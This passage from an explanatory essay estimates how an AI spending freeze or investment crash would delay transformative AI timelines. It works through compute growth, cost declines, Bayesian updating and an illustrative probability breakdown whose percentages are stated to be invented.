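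| | Years to gain 1,000-fold | Years to gain a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Spending frozen | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Spending frozen and algorithmic progress halved | 7.3 | 14.6 |

A spending freeze adds two years if transformative AI is fairly close and about four if it is twice as far away on this scale. If algorithmic progress also slows, these delays grow to roughly five and nine years. A spending limit should therefore matter less to a forecaster who thinks transformative AI is near than to one who thinks it is distant.

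A freeze in yearly spending would also take time to have its full effect, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they had. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze, the total stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, assuming companies retired no chips. Epoch AI makes a similar point and sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly if compute growth slows.

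Existing abilities would keep getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Businesses that can't afford to use AI for some task now might soon be able to, even if the best models stopped improving.

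That could make AI more transformative without more spending on training. It is also relevant to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 16 percent, because they expected hardware costs to fall by at most 100-fold in 15 years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since theirs leaves out software and Epoch AI's applies to scores that some model has already achieved. The 13-fold rate might also slow in a freeze, because developers often make small models cheaper by training them on the outputs of larger ones.

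### What a crash would do to timelines

A burst bubble would reduce the money available for AI, and it might also be evidence that the technology is less promising than investors had thought. Forecasters need to treat these effects separately.

The delay from a funding shortage depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts. If spending froze for three years and then resumed its old growth, the calculation above implies a delay of about 1.3 years, or about two years if algorithmic progress also halved. If spending first fell by half and then froze at that level, the delay would be about three months longer, because developers gain a factor of two in that time at today's pace. The delay would be shorter if spending later caught up.

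A crash could hurt research more than these averages suggest. Some forecasters expect investors to demand profits, which would push developers to move staff and compute from research into products. If Anthropic had to fund itself from its May 2026 revenue of $47 billion a year and spent half of it on compute, it could afford about 2.8 gigawatts at $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute at five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic would then have to give up about half its compute, and most of the cut would probably fall on research.

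Other forecasters expect less disruption because profitable companies such as Google can develop frontier models without outside investors. A crash might then leave fewer companies doing the work but not delay it much. This argument is weaker if the crash also reduces those companies' income.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give one of the few explicit probabilities. They thought a severe depression would have a 50% chance of delaying transformative AI past 2043. That figure partly reflects their view that transformative AI would arrive only shortly before 2043, if it arrived by then at all, so even a short delay would push it past that date. Someone who expects it in 2030 should give a much lower probability.

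How much a crash should change a forecast about the technology depends on what caused it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that current methods will lead to transformative AI within ten years, and puts the chance of a crash at 30 percent if they will lead to it and 60 percent if they won't. After a crash, the forecaster should lower the 40 percent estimate to 25 percent. But a crash caused by a war or a jump in interest rates would be about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change the estimate. Anyone who would become more sceptical after a crash should also become somewhat less sceptical when revenue and investment beat expectations, as they did in 2026.

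### Assigning probabilities

A forecaster can combine these pieces in the following way. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. **Choose a date and define the outcomes.** Take the end of 2031. A halt means that lack of money prevents any record training run for three years. A slowdown means that lack of money cuts the growth of record runs from fivefold to less than about 2.2-fold a year, half the present pace on a log scale. Anything else counts as no effect.

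2. **Estimate the chance that money runs short by then.** The ceiling formula gives a date for each combination of ceiling and growth rate. Lower the chance if AI seems likely to earn enough to raise the ceiling first, and raise it if a crash seems likely before spending gets that far. Suppose the answer is 60 percent.

3. **Estimate the chance of a halt if money does run short.** All developers would have to stop, including those with their own cash or government support, and none could use a larger share of existing chips to set a record. Suppose this is 5 percent. The overall chance of a halt is then 60 percent of 5 percent, or 3 percent.

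4. **Estimate the chance that a shortage has no visible effect by the chosen date.** Developers might make up for it by taking compute from other uses, or it might come too late to slow record runs before 2032. At 20 percent, this adds 12 percent to the 40 percent chance that money never runs short, so the total for no effect is 52 percent.

5. **Give the rest to a slowdown.** That leaves 45 percent. Use the frozen-spending calculation to turn it into years of delay, with separate results for transformative AI that is near and far away.

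6. **Repeat with other inputs.** If money is 80 percent likely to run short, the chances become 4 percent for a halt, 60 percent for a slowdown and 36 percent for no effect. Algorithmic progress needs a range as well, because it affects the length of any delay. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.
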